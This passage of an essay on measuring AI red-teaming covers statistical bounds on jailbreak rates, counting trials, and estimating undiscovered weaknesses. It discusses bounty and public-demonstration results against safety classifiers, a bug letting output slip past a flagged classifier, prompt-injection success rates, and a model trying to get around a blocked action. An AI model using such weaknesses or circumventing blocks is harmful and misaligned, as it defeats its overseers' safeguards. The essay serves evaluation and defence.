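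A high attack success rate is therefore a poor reason to trust a red team's clean results, unless the team succeeds much less often against acceptable models. Kaur chose the 90%, 85% and 10% for illustration, and real values would be hard to measure. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires positive controls, and a few controls give only an imprecise estimate. If a procedure succeeded against ten out of ten unsafe models, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on its miss rate, so its true success rate could still be as low as 74%. Using 74% instead of 90% in the example reduces the evidence from 3.17 bits to 1.8.

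### What counts as one trial

All these formulas depend on *n*, the number of independent trials, which testers can count in several ways. For a fixed list of prompts, each prompt can be a trial, with a correction for similar prompts. For adaptive testing, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the response to the last. A second trial would need a different person, or a fresh run of the program, starting with no knowledge of the first.

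Even with a fixed list of prompts, the share of prompts that produce a harmful response can differ from the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced an answer that Anthropic judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Users would want to know the share of harmful responses, because responses are what they receive. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, that share could be anywhere from 0.2% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

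Collecting only one response per prompt simplifies the counting but makes the result less reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different random settings. A single response differed from the model's usual behaviour for about 7.5% of prompts.

Developers rarely publish enough information to settle this. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025. Only one harm rate in the nine documents came with exact counts of both harmful results and tests, and no document reported how strongly the results were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover reports from 2026, some of which give more detail in places. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, for example, gave exact counts for the test in which the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

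Hours are even harder to interpret than prompts. By the rule of three, a thousand hours without a finding, the figure Anthropic gave for its Fable 5 bounty, would mean a rate of at most 3 / 1,000 per hour, or one finding every 333 hours. This assumes that the hours are independent and the testers equally skilled. But an expert is more likely than a beginner to find a failure in an hour, and a tester's fiftieth hour builds on the previous 49.

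How the hours are divided matters too. If a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of work on the same idea, 100 testers who each spend ten hours will not find it, although they work 1,000 hours between them. Twenty-five testers who spend 40 hours each also work 1,000 hours, and any of them might succeed. It is therefore safer to count each tester as one trial:

| Testers | Hours each | 95% upper bound on the share of such testers who would succeed |
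|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.6% |

The 0.6% in the bottom row is the lowest bound, but it applies only to people who give up after two hours. The 26% bound is much weaker but covers a much more serious attacker. A reader needs both the number of testers and the hours each one worked, and a total of 1,000 hours gives neither. Even separate testers aren't fully independent if they share tips or have all read the same papers.

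### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty and demonstration

Anthropic tested one family of safeguards twice within a few months and got opposite results, so we can use the tests to compare these ways of counting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards. Anthropic wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate examples of each. It used these examples to train one classifier that checks what the user writes and another that checks the answer as it appears.

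Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had about two months, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted described such a jailbreak. The prototype was too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site.

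One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that a software error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its answer, and they didn't count the report because the classifiers had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could still have exploited the error. The result of zero therefore applies to the classifiers and not to the whole system that people attacked.

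Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days of a public demonstration that opened in February 2025. Four participants did so in the last two days. One of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another a borderline case.

| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Prototype with a very high refusal rate | Probably the updated version |
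| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 "active" ones | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Feedback on answers | After submitting a report, usually with one retry | Immediate, from an automatic grader |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The updated version had new classifiers, trained from a smaller model with different rules, and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's post doesn't explicitly state that the demonstration used this version, but the version's rules covered chemical weapons, as the demonstration did. The universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that the bounty's participants missed a weakness in the prototype, because the prototype may not have had the weakness that the jailbreak exploited.

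The different results also do not show that the updated version was weaker. The table compares what each way of counting allowed after the bounty with what happened in the demonstration.

| Trial unit | Clean trials in the bounty | 95% upper bound | Result of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 3,000 | 1 universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours | 1 in 3,700 hours |
| Tester | 183 | 1.6% of testers, or 1 in 62 | 1 of 339 testers |
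| Campaign | 1 | 95% of campaigns | 1 of 1 campaign |

By every count, the bounty's clean result was compatible with a universal jailbreak in the next test. At a rate of one per 1,000 hours, the demonstration could have produced three or four. If the prototype had been exactly as hard to jailbreak as the system in the demonstration, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, it would have had a 44% chance (e^(−3,000/3,700)) of going 3,000 hours without one. Luck alone could easily explain why one test found a universal jailbreak and the other didn't.

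The demonstration also suggests that some hours of testing are more likely to succeed than others. All four successes came in the last two of the seven days. If participants had spread their time evenly and every hour had been equally likely to bring success, the chance of that would be (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. Participants may have worked harder near the end, since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. But even if half the hours came in the last two days, the chance would be only 6%. More likely, participants needed several days to learn how the safeguards behaved.

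If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it could have truthfully reported perhaps 2,600 hours without anyone passing all eight questions.

The counts are less exact than they look. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent on the bounty from message timestamps, adjusted to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" was a cautious choice. They counted participants as active if they had sent at least 15 messages and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Counting all 405 people they invited would have lowered the bound per tester from 1.6% to 0.7%, even though many of them had hardly tried.

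For the demonstration, Anthropic counted only people who had passed at least one question, and the success rate among them was 1 in 339. In total, 13,960 people took part and spent more than 10,000 hours, so the success rate among everyone who tried was about 1 in 14,000.

Anthropic has continued to change these safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank bounty participants, UK AISI, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the newer system. Adding up the hours spent on all versions would not give a bound for any one of them, because each change could have removed old weaknesses or introduced new ones.

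### From tested prompts to real attackers

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to attacks like those tested. If the library's chatbot reveals endings only to people who ask in Welsh, 10,000 tests in English will find no failures and give a bound of 0.03%. That bound is correct for English, but an attacker who asks in Welsh succeeds every time. A million more tests in English would lower the bound without making the chatbot any safer from this attacker.

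Kaur makes the same point mathematically. A kind of request can be extremely rare in the tests and very common among attackers, so the failure rate in the tests places no limit on the rate in use unless the two sets of requests are related in some known way. A developer could assume, for example, that no kind of request is more than ten times as common among attackers as in the tests. The attackers' success rate would then be at most ten times the failure rate in the tests. For 520 independent prompts with no failures, the bound would rise from 0.57% to 5.7%. If some requests could be 174 times as common, the bound would reach 100% and be useless.

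This kind of assumption can be reasonable for ordinary users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict how often a model will misbehave across a very large number of future requests, based on how likely each request in a smaller sample is to cause the misbehaviour. The method relies on the hope that, for many risks, past requests resemble future ones. People will probably ask for book recommendations next month much as they did last month, and a developer can check whether they do.

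Attackers choose their requests according to what works. Once someone discovers that questions in Welsh get answered, she will ask all her questions in Welsh and may tell others to do the same. The most successful request can therefore become thousands of times more common than it was in any test. Drug trials have less of this problem because patients don't search for the circumstances in which a drug will harm them.

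Kaur also compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with each other but only about 0.06 with the real messages. The benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, and their designers never meant them to, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur couldn't check this because she knew of no large public collection of real attacks, and she considers building one more urgent than making benchmarks bigger. Such a collection would show only past attacks, and attackers could change their methods as soon as developers blocked the old ones.

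## Estimating what remains undiscovered

The pattern of weaknesses a red team finds is evidence about what it missed. Error seeding also gives an estimate of what remains, but someone has to plant weaknesses first. Other methods need only a careful record of what the testers found.

### The chance that the next success is new

Suppose the library's testers have got the chatbot to reveal an ending 200 times, using 40 techniques. Some techniques worked dozens of times, but 12 worked only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new technique is

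techniques that worked exactly once / successes = 12 / 200 = 6%

The reason is that 12 of the 200 successes used a technique that appears in none of the other 199. Each of those 12, or 6% of the total, would have been a new discovery if it had come last. The next success should have about the same chance of using a new technique, as long as the testers keep working in the same way.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) reports that the biologists Fisher, Corbet and Williams had already used counts of rarely seen species to learn about species nobody had caught. Efron and Thisted later treated the words in Shakespeare's known works as species, and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in those works.

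The 6% is a share of successes. If the 200 successes took 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new technique is only 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%. The 6% also doesn't show how many techniques remain. There might be one that would account for 6% of future successes, or 600 that would account for 0.01% each. A related estimate, called Chao1, uses the number of techniques that worked exactly twice. If there are nine of these, the number still unseen is about

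12² / (2 × 9) = 8

Two hundred successes are not many for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the individual techniques are. With *N* successes, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *N*)

of the true value. For 200 successes this is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee only puts the true chance below 42%. For 20,000 successes it is less than four points. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the formula has to cover the worst case.

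The estimate also depends on what counts as the same technique. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied Good-Turing to items drawn from language models and grouped them by how many words they shared. With a fine grouping, nearly every item had its own group, and the estimated chance of finding something new stayed near 100%. The library's testers could get the same result by treating every new wording as a new technique. If they instead sorted their successes into six broad classes, each class would probably appear many times and the estimate would be 0%.

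Most recent work of this kind on language models concerns knowledge rather than attacks. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), for example, estimates how many theorems a model knows. Red-teaming papers tend to report only what the testers found. Wei and colleagues measured how quickly their program found weaknesses and how much its attacks differed from known ones, but none of their six measures estimates how many weaknesses remained undiscovered.

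### Fuzzing as the discovery of species

Software testers have used these methods for longer. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared a fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species. He ran American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) for a week on libjpeg-turbo, which many browsers use to read images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
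|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that exactly one input took | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected time until the next new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No input had crashed the program. Böhme calls the chance that the next input causes the first crash the residual risk. He counted a crash as a new species, so this risk is at most the chance that the next input reveals a new species.

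The rule of three gives a much smaller bound after 12 hours, about 0.05 in a million, because it is based only on crashes. But it would give the same bound even if AFL had found no new paths since the first hour. The Good-Turing estimate shows that AFL was still finding new behaviour every minute or two, which was a good reason to keep going.

The estimate that AFL had found 97.9% of paths was too high. It implied a total of about 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

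One likely reason is that AFL adapts. These estimates assume that every input is an independent draw from the same source, but AFL builds new inputs from those that reach new code, so one lucky find can open up a new area of the program. After ten minutes, Böhme's method forecast that AFL would raise statement coverage from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but coverage reached 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts were within one percentage point. A red team that discovers a new approach and then develops it could cause a similar jump.

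Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz tried to correct for this in a paper on estimating residual risk for fuzzers that use feedback, published at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2021. Liyanage (2021) pointed out that such estimates already existed for fuzzers that don't use feedback.

Even with a perfect correction, the estimate would cover only inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) argue in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that what the estimate means depends on who does the sampling. A fuzzer's record can be used to estimate how likely the fuzzer is to find something new. If the record comes from ordinary people trying a product before release, the same calculation estimates how likely the next user is to encounter an unknown defect.

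They call the result a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, a program had 20 equally common bugs and users had met bugs 25 times. The average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual runs. A developer relying on a single test of this size would understate the risk almost half the time.

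The calculation also needs a record of every encounter, including repeats. Many bug bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, so later finders have little reason to report it. If the library kept only the first report of each technique, all 40 would appear once and the estimate would be 40 / 40, or 100%.

### Comparing what two teams find

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two independent searches. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked animals in the next catch. With two red teams, the weaknesses one team finds serve as the marked animals.

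Suppose Team A finds 30 weaknesses in the library's chatbot, Team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of Team A's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, the total is

24 / 0.4 = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

The two teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different weaknesses between them, so about 18 remain. This estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so anywhere from none to about 33 may remain undiscovered.

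A bigger problem is that some weaknesses are easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. The next table shows a chatbot that has 108 weaknesses but would give the same results.

| | Easy weaknesses | Hard weaknesses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| Found by Team A | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Found by Team B | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Found by both | 10 | 2 | 12 |
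| Found by neither | 1 | 65 | 66 |

The library would estimate 18 undiscovered weaknesses when there are 66. Most of the weaknesses that both teams found are easy ones, and this overlap makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

If the library could tell which weaknesses were hard, it could apply the formula to each column and get the right answers, 18 and 90. But the 90 would depend on an overlap of only two. One more shared hard weakness would lower the estimate to 60, and one fewer would raise it to 180.

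Teams that share tips or have read the same papers also overlap more, which lowers the estimate further. Dividing the work raises it. If Team A concentrates on spoilers and Team B on borrowing records, they may have only three weaknesses in common, and the estimate rises to 240. A developer using this method therefore has to give both teams the same task and keep them apart. Because the second team can't rediscover a weakness that has been fixed, the developer must also wait until that team has finished before fixing what the first team found.

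### The cost of each further discovery

A discovery curve shows how the number of weaknesses found grows with effort. It usually rises quickly and then flattens. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much it flattens across nearly 300 programs, using two fuzzers and more than four years of processor time.

They found that to make each further discovery in the same amount of time, they had to multiply the number of machines, often by about the same factor. If a hundredfold increase in machines reveals five new bugs, another hundredfold increase should reveal at most about five more. Adding machines did make it much faster to find the same bugs again. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to repeat one set of crashes fell from almost six hours to less than a minute.

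A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a chatbot has ten weaknesses. A random attempt finds the easiest one once in 1,000 tries and the next once in 2,000, with the odds halving for each weakness after that. The easiest takes about 1,000 attempts to find and the hardest about 512,000, so doubling the number of attempts finds roughly one more weakness.

Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by running ordinary fuzzing campaigns and dividing the recorded times, which assumes that machines can share every discovery instantly. Real machines would do worse. The pattern also had exceptions. On Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more than eight did in the same time. On another program, libxml2, discoveries unexpectedly sped up after a slower phase, so a curve that has flattened may not stay flat.

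If OpenAI's 700,000-hour search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 followed the same pattern, another 700,000 hours would find at most about as many new jailbreaks as the last 350,000 hours did. A reader could use this to judge whether the search was close to exhausted, but would need to know when each jailbreak was found, which the total number of hours doesn't show.

The curve also describes only one search method, so it couldn't have predicted UK AISI's quick success against the same model. But an attacker who uses the developer's method can quickly rediscover whatever the developer found, so it is dangerous to leave a known jailbreak unfixed just because finding it took a lot of computing.

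### Time to the first break

If testers nearly always succeed eventually, it may be more useful to measure how long they take. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, using an attack that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would not have shown this improvement.

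The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on what the testers ask for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of UK AISI's red team, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This 30-fold difference within one model is almost as large as the 40-fold improvement between the two models in the report. The developer could truthfully quote the five-hour figure, but a reader might wrongly assume that it applied to everything the model should refuse.

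Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". A single waiting time is also very noisy. In Böhme's experiment, after 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, when the expected wait was less than two minutes. After 24 hours, it had found one just 31 seconds earlier, when the expected wait was 15 minutes. Someone looking only at the latest discovery would have concluded that new paths were becoming easier to find.

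If testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour, one success after seven hours is compatible with an average of anywhere from two hours to more than 11 days (a 95% confidence interval). The "40-fold" figure is therefore imprecise. The later model required a new attack, which is probably better evidence of progress than the exact ratio.

Newer figures, such as the six hours The Decoder reported for GPT-5.5, don't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025. They concern hacking rather than biology, and the testers' methods may have improved too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers using a custom algorithm to send an AI system thousands of automated prompts after it refused. Testers can do far more in an hour with such a tool than by typing prompts themselves.

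Time to the first break is also a poor measure of how many weaknesses there are. A model with one weakness that is moderately hard to find and a model with 50 that are very hard to find might both take seven hours to break. Repeating the test after each repair is more informative. If the next jailbreaks take 20 hours and then 60, the testers are probably running out of weaknesses they know how to find. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round, which suggests that many remained.

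Some testers estimate the cost of an attack instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This is a good comparison because all four models were tested under identical conditions. But given UK AISI's results, the two that withstood the attacks may still be breakable.

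### Why attackers don't fit the estimates

All these methods predict future discoveries from past ones. This works best when the same kind of search continues, but attackers can change how they search at any time.

Attackers also copy each other. Suppose one of the library's testers posts a technique online, and readers use it to get another 800 endings from the chatbot. The record now contains 1,000 successes, of which 12 used a technique that worked only once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls from 6% to 1.2%. The lower figure is a reasonable prediction for people copying the post, but the chatbot has the same weaknesses as before. If the library then blocks the popular technique, readers will start looking for others, and the chance that the next success uses a new technique will rise again.

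Better tools have a similar effect. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its latest automated attackers, which is sensible because they are more likely to find something. But the older attackers' findings then become a poor guide to what will turn up next. An old attacker might have stopped finding anything new, giving an estimate near zero, while a new one succeeds with an unfamiliar technique on its first day. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had also developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expected attacks to keep getting more complex.

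Ordinary users are easier to predict, so the library could use Good-Turing with more confidence for accidental spoilers than for deliberate attacks.

For deliberate attacks, a high estimate is more useful than a low one. If 30% of a red team's latest successes used techniques that worked only once, the team is still learning how to break the chatbot and it is too early to stop. If the estimate is close to zero, the team may have found nearly everything its methods can find, so the library would probably learn more by hiring a different team than by paying the same one for another month.

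## What a defensible claim must state

The library could publish everything its red team has learned, but most readers will see only a sentence or two. Suppose it writes, "Red-teaming found no way to make the chatbot reveal a borrower's record." That sentence leaves out seven things, and each omission allows very different readings.

| What the sentence leaves out | It could mean | It could also mean |
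|---|---|---|
| Harms and techniques in scope | Testers also hid instructions in web reviews | Testers only typed direct questions |
| The exact system | They tested the chatbot on the library's website | They tested an earlier version, or the model alone |
| The attacker's access and budget | Experts had a month and could see which safeguard had blocked them | Volunteers had an afternoon |
| What counted as failure | Any hint about what someone had borrowed | Only a complete record with the borrower's name |
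| Detection power | The testers had found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses | Nobody had checked whether they could find any |
| The result with its bound | No failures in 5,000 independent attempts, so a rate of at most 0.06% | No failures in 50, so a rate of at most 6% |
| The date | Last week | Two years ago, before the chatbot had a memory |

These details can change the meaning of a real claim just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a program that gives vetted defenders more access. The statement that Astra rarely writes exploits is therefore true with the standard safeguards but not under Daybreak Blue.

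The number of attempts an attacker gets makes a similar difference. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections. In tests by Gray Swan, the contest company, attackers given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time. At OpenAI's internal rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist.

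Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra for jailbreaks, and OpenAI reported that they found none "that met these criteria". To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock something OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Without the mention of criteria, a reader might conclude that nobody outside the company had got any forbidden answers, which OpenAI did not claim.

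A test's scope can be narrower than its name suggests. Anthropic's account of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block also lists related activities that they don't cover, including fraud without malware, bypassing CAPTCHAs, and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Other safeguards cover some of these. A test of the cybersecurity classifiers could therefore find no failures even if the model had helped with a scam.

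Dates matter even for a published report, because both the report and the tests behind it can change. OpenAI revised the Astra system card three times in the month it appeared. In one alignment test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs, but the figure was 7.3% after OpenAI slightly updated the test.

### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm. Some fields are counts, such as the number of trials, the number of failures and the number of responses per prompt. Others are calculated from these counts.

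One field states the strongest claim the evidence supports. If a model refuses all 520 prompts in a test, its developer could claim that the result shifts the odds tenfold towards safety for a harm that an unsafe model would produce once in 100 prompts. For a harm that an unsafe model would produce once in 10,000 prompts, the developer could claim only an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the rate of harmful responses.

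Kaur writes that developers already hold all the data the template requires. That seems optimistic, because several fields are hard to fill in:

- **The correlation between similar prompts.** After a clean result, the developer has to borrow an estimate from another test or assume an upper limit.
- **The success rate against acceptable models.** Measuring this requires models that are known to be acceptable, and developers run these tests because they don't know which models are.
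- **The amount of evidence needed.** This depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test and how bad it would be to release an unsafe one.
- **The distance between test prompts and real attacks.** Nobody has a large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

Kaur acknowledges the second problem and suggests using an upper limit. Suppose a red-teaming procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, and the developer can show only that it succeeds against at most half of acceptable ones. A clean trial then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at least 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

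For the amount of evidence, Kaur gives a formula:

required reduction in the odds = (cost of releasing an unsafe model / cost of an unnecessary delay) × starting odds that the model is unsafe

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold. If the alternative is a model with half the harm rate, that takes 915 prompts with no harmful response when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. A regulator who considers an unsafe release only ten times as bad needs about half as many. People will disagree about the starting odds and about how much worse an unsafe release is, but if the developer publishes the values it used, readers can substitute their own.

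The template also lacks separate fields for the date, the safeguards that were on, and the testers' hours and access. A developer could complete all 22 fields for a version of its product that no longer exists, and readers might not notice.

Kaur also wants developers to register, before testing begins, the harms they will test for and their decision criteria. Otherwise a developer can turn a bad result into a good one by redefining failure afterwards.

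### What counts as a jailbreak

After the dispute over Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | Even experts work much faster |
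| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives the level, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Assessors can raise the level afterwards, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

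Suppose a red team finds 40 jailbreaks. Thirty give the attacker nothing that a search engine wouldn't, nine are low or medium severity, and one is high severity but works for only one kind of attack. The developer could truthfully report 40 jailbreaks, ten that give the attacker more than a search engine would, one that is high severity, or no universal jailbreaks. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't work out the others.

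A scale like this makes reports more precise, but the same jailbreak can move between levels. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

It is sensible to measure severity by what an attacker gains, but that gain can change while a model's safeguards stay the same, so a severity rating needs a date too. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the better-protected model become less severe. Severity can also rise overnight when someone publishes a previously confidential jailbreak.

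*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of axes: universality, depth, what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it has spread. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that gets one answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although UK AISI's progress against Fable 5 was largely in depth, from single answers to agentic tasks.

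#### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

Developers have good reasons to give universal jailbreaks more weight. Many serious attacks have several steps, and a jailbreak that helps with only one leaves the attacker to do the rest alone. OpenAI makes this argument about biological weapons in the Astra system card. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. Narrow jailbreaks are also so common that a developer who treated them all as emergencies would struggle to find time for the worst ones.

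But an attacker may need help with only one step. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk areas. An attacker may also be able to combine several narrow jailbreaks, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a severity level. OpenAI prioritizes widely reusable attacks but also tracks narrow failures that enable an important step towards severe harm.

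The word "universal" also needs a definition. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, a jailbreak that got answers to nine of the ten forbidden questions would not have counted, although an attacker might have needed only those nine. Developers should probably state how many tasks a jailbreak must unlock to be universal, and report the number and severity of narrower jailbreaks separately.

### Comparing two models

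Many claims about safety are comparisons, such as "our most robust model yet". Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates.

The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two rates must measure the same kind of thing. A medical researcher wouldn't compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A comparison of attack success rates must use the same definition of success, requests from the same range of harms, and attackers with comparable resources and numbers of attempts.

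The second condition is measurement validity, which means each measured rate must be a good estimate of the true one. One threat is a test whose prompts aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study had used to test for forbidden political activity, and found that only one asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

Another threat is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. If *a* is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

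(share of harmful answers that the judge recognises) × *a* + (share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. The judge correctly flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, those figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, but the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

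#### OpenAI's 91.5% and 59%

Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gave few details of the tests, but the system card supplied most of what a reader needs. OpenAI tested both models on the same fixed set of attacks, without the extra safeguards that protect the public product. AI attackers had written the attacks specifically to get past GPT models.

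The comparison largely meets the condition of coherence, since both models were tested with the same prompts, the same definition of success and no production safeguards. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol).

Its size is harder to interpret because of how OpenAI chose the attacks. Suppose two models each resist 80% of all attacks but have unrelated weaknesses. On a test made up only of attacks that had beaten the first model, the first would score 0% and the second 80%. OpenAI's set was less extreme, but OpenAI expected older models to do badly on it because the attackers had designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models.

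The biology results show how strongly the choice of prompts can affect a score. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the "severe" biology attacks in the jailbreak set. In a separate OpenAI test, it responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests drawn from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use.

Astra's training may also have given it an advantage. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, but the other half may have resembled attacks that Astra had already learned to resist. Even if Astra refused every prompt in the other half, its overall refusal rate of 91.5% means that it refused at least 83% of the prompts from the new attacker, which is still high. Separate results for the two halves, for both models, would make the comparison much more informative.

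A reader also needs the judge's error rates for each model. Only very uneven errors could explain a difference of 32.5 percentage points, so Astra is very probably better at refusing attacks of this kind.

The 8.5% figure doesn't measure how often attacks on the public product succeed. Ordinary attackers face additional safeguards, which should make success less likely, but they can also adapt and try many times. OpenAI tested adaptive attackers separately and found an improvement too, which is better evidence that Astra's robustness extends beyond the fixed set.

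A model can also improve its score by refusing more of everything. OpenAI warned that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, might reflect a general tendency to refuse. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. A claim of greater robustness should therefore include the refusal rate for harmless requests.

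### When a claim expires

A claim about a test can remain true long after it has stopped being a good guide to the product.

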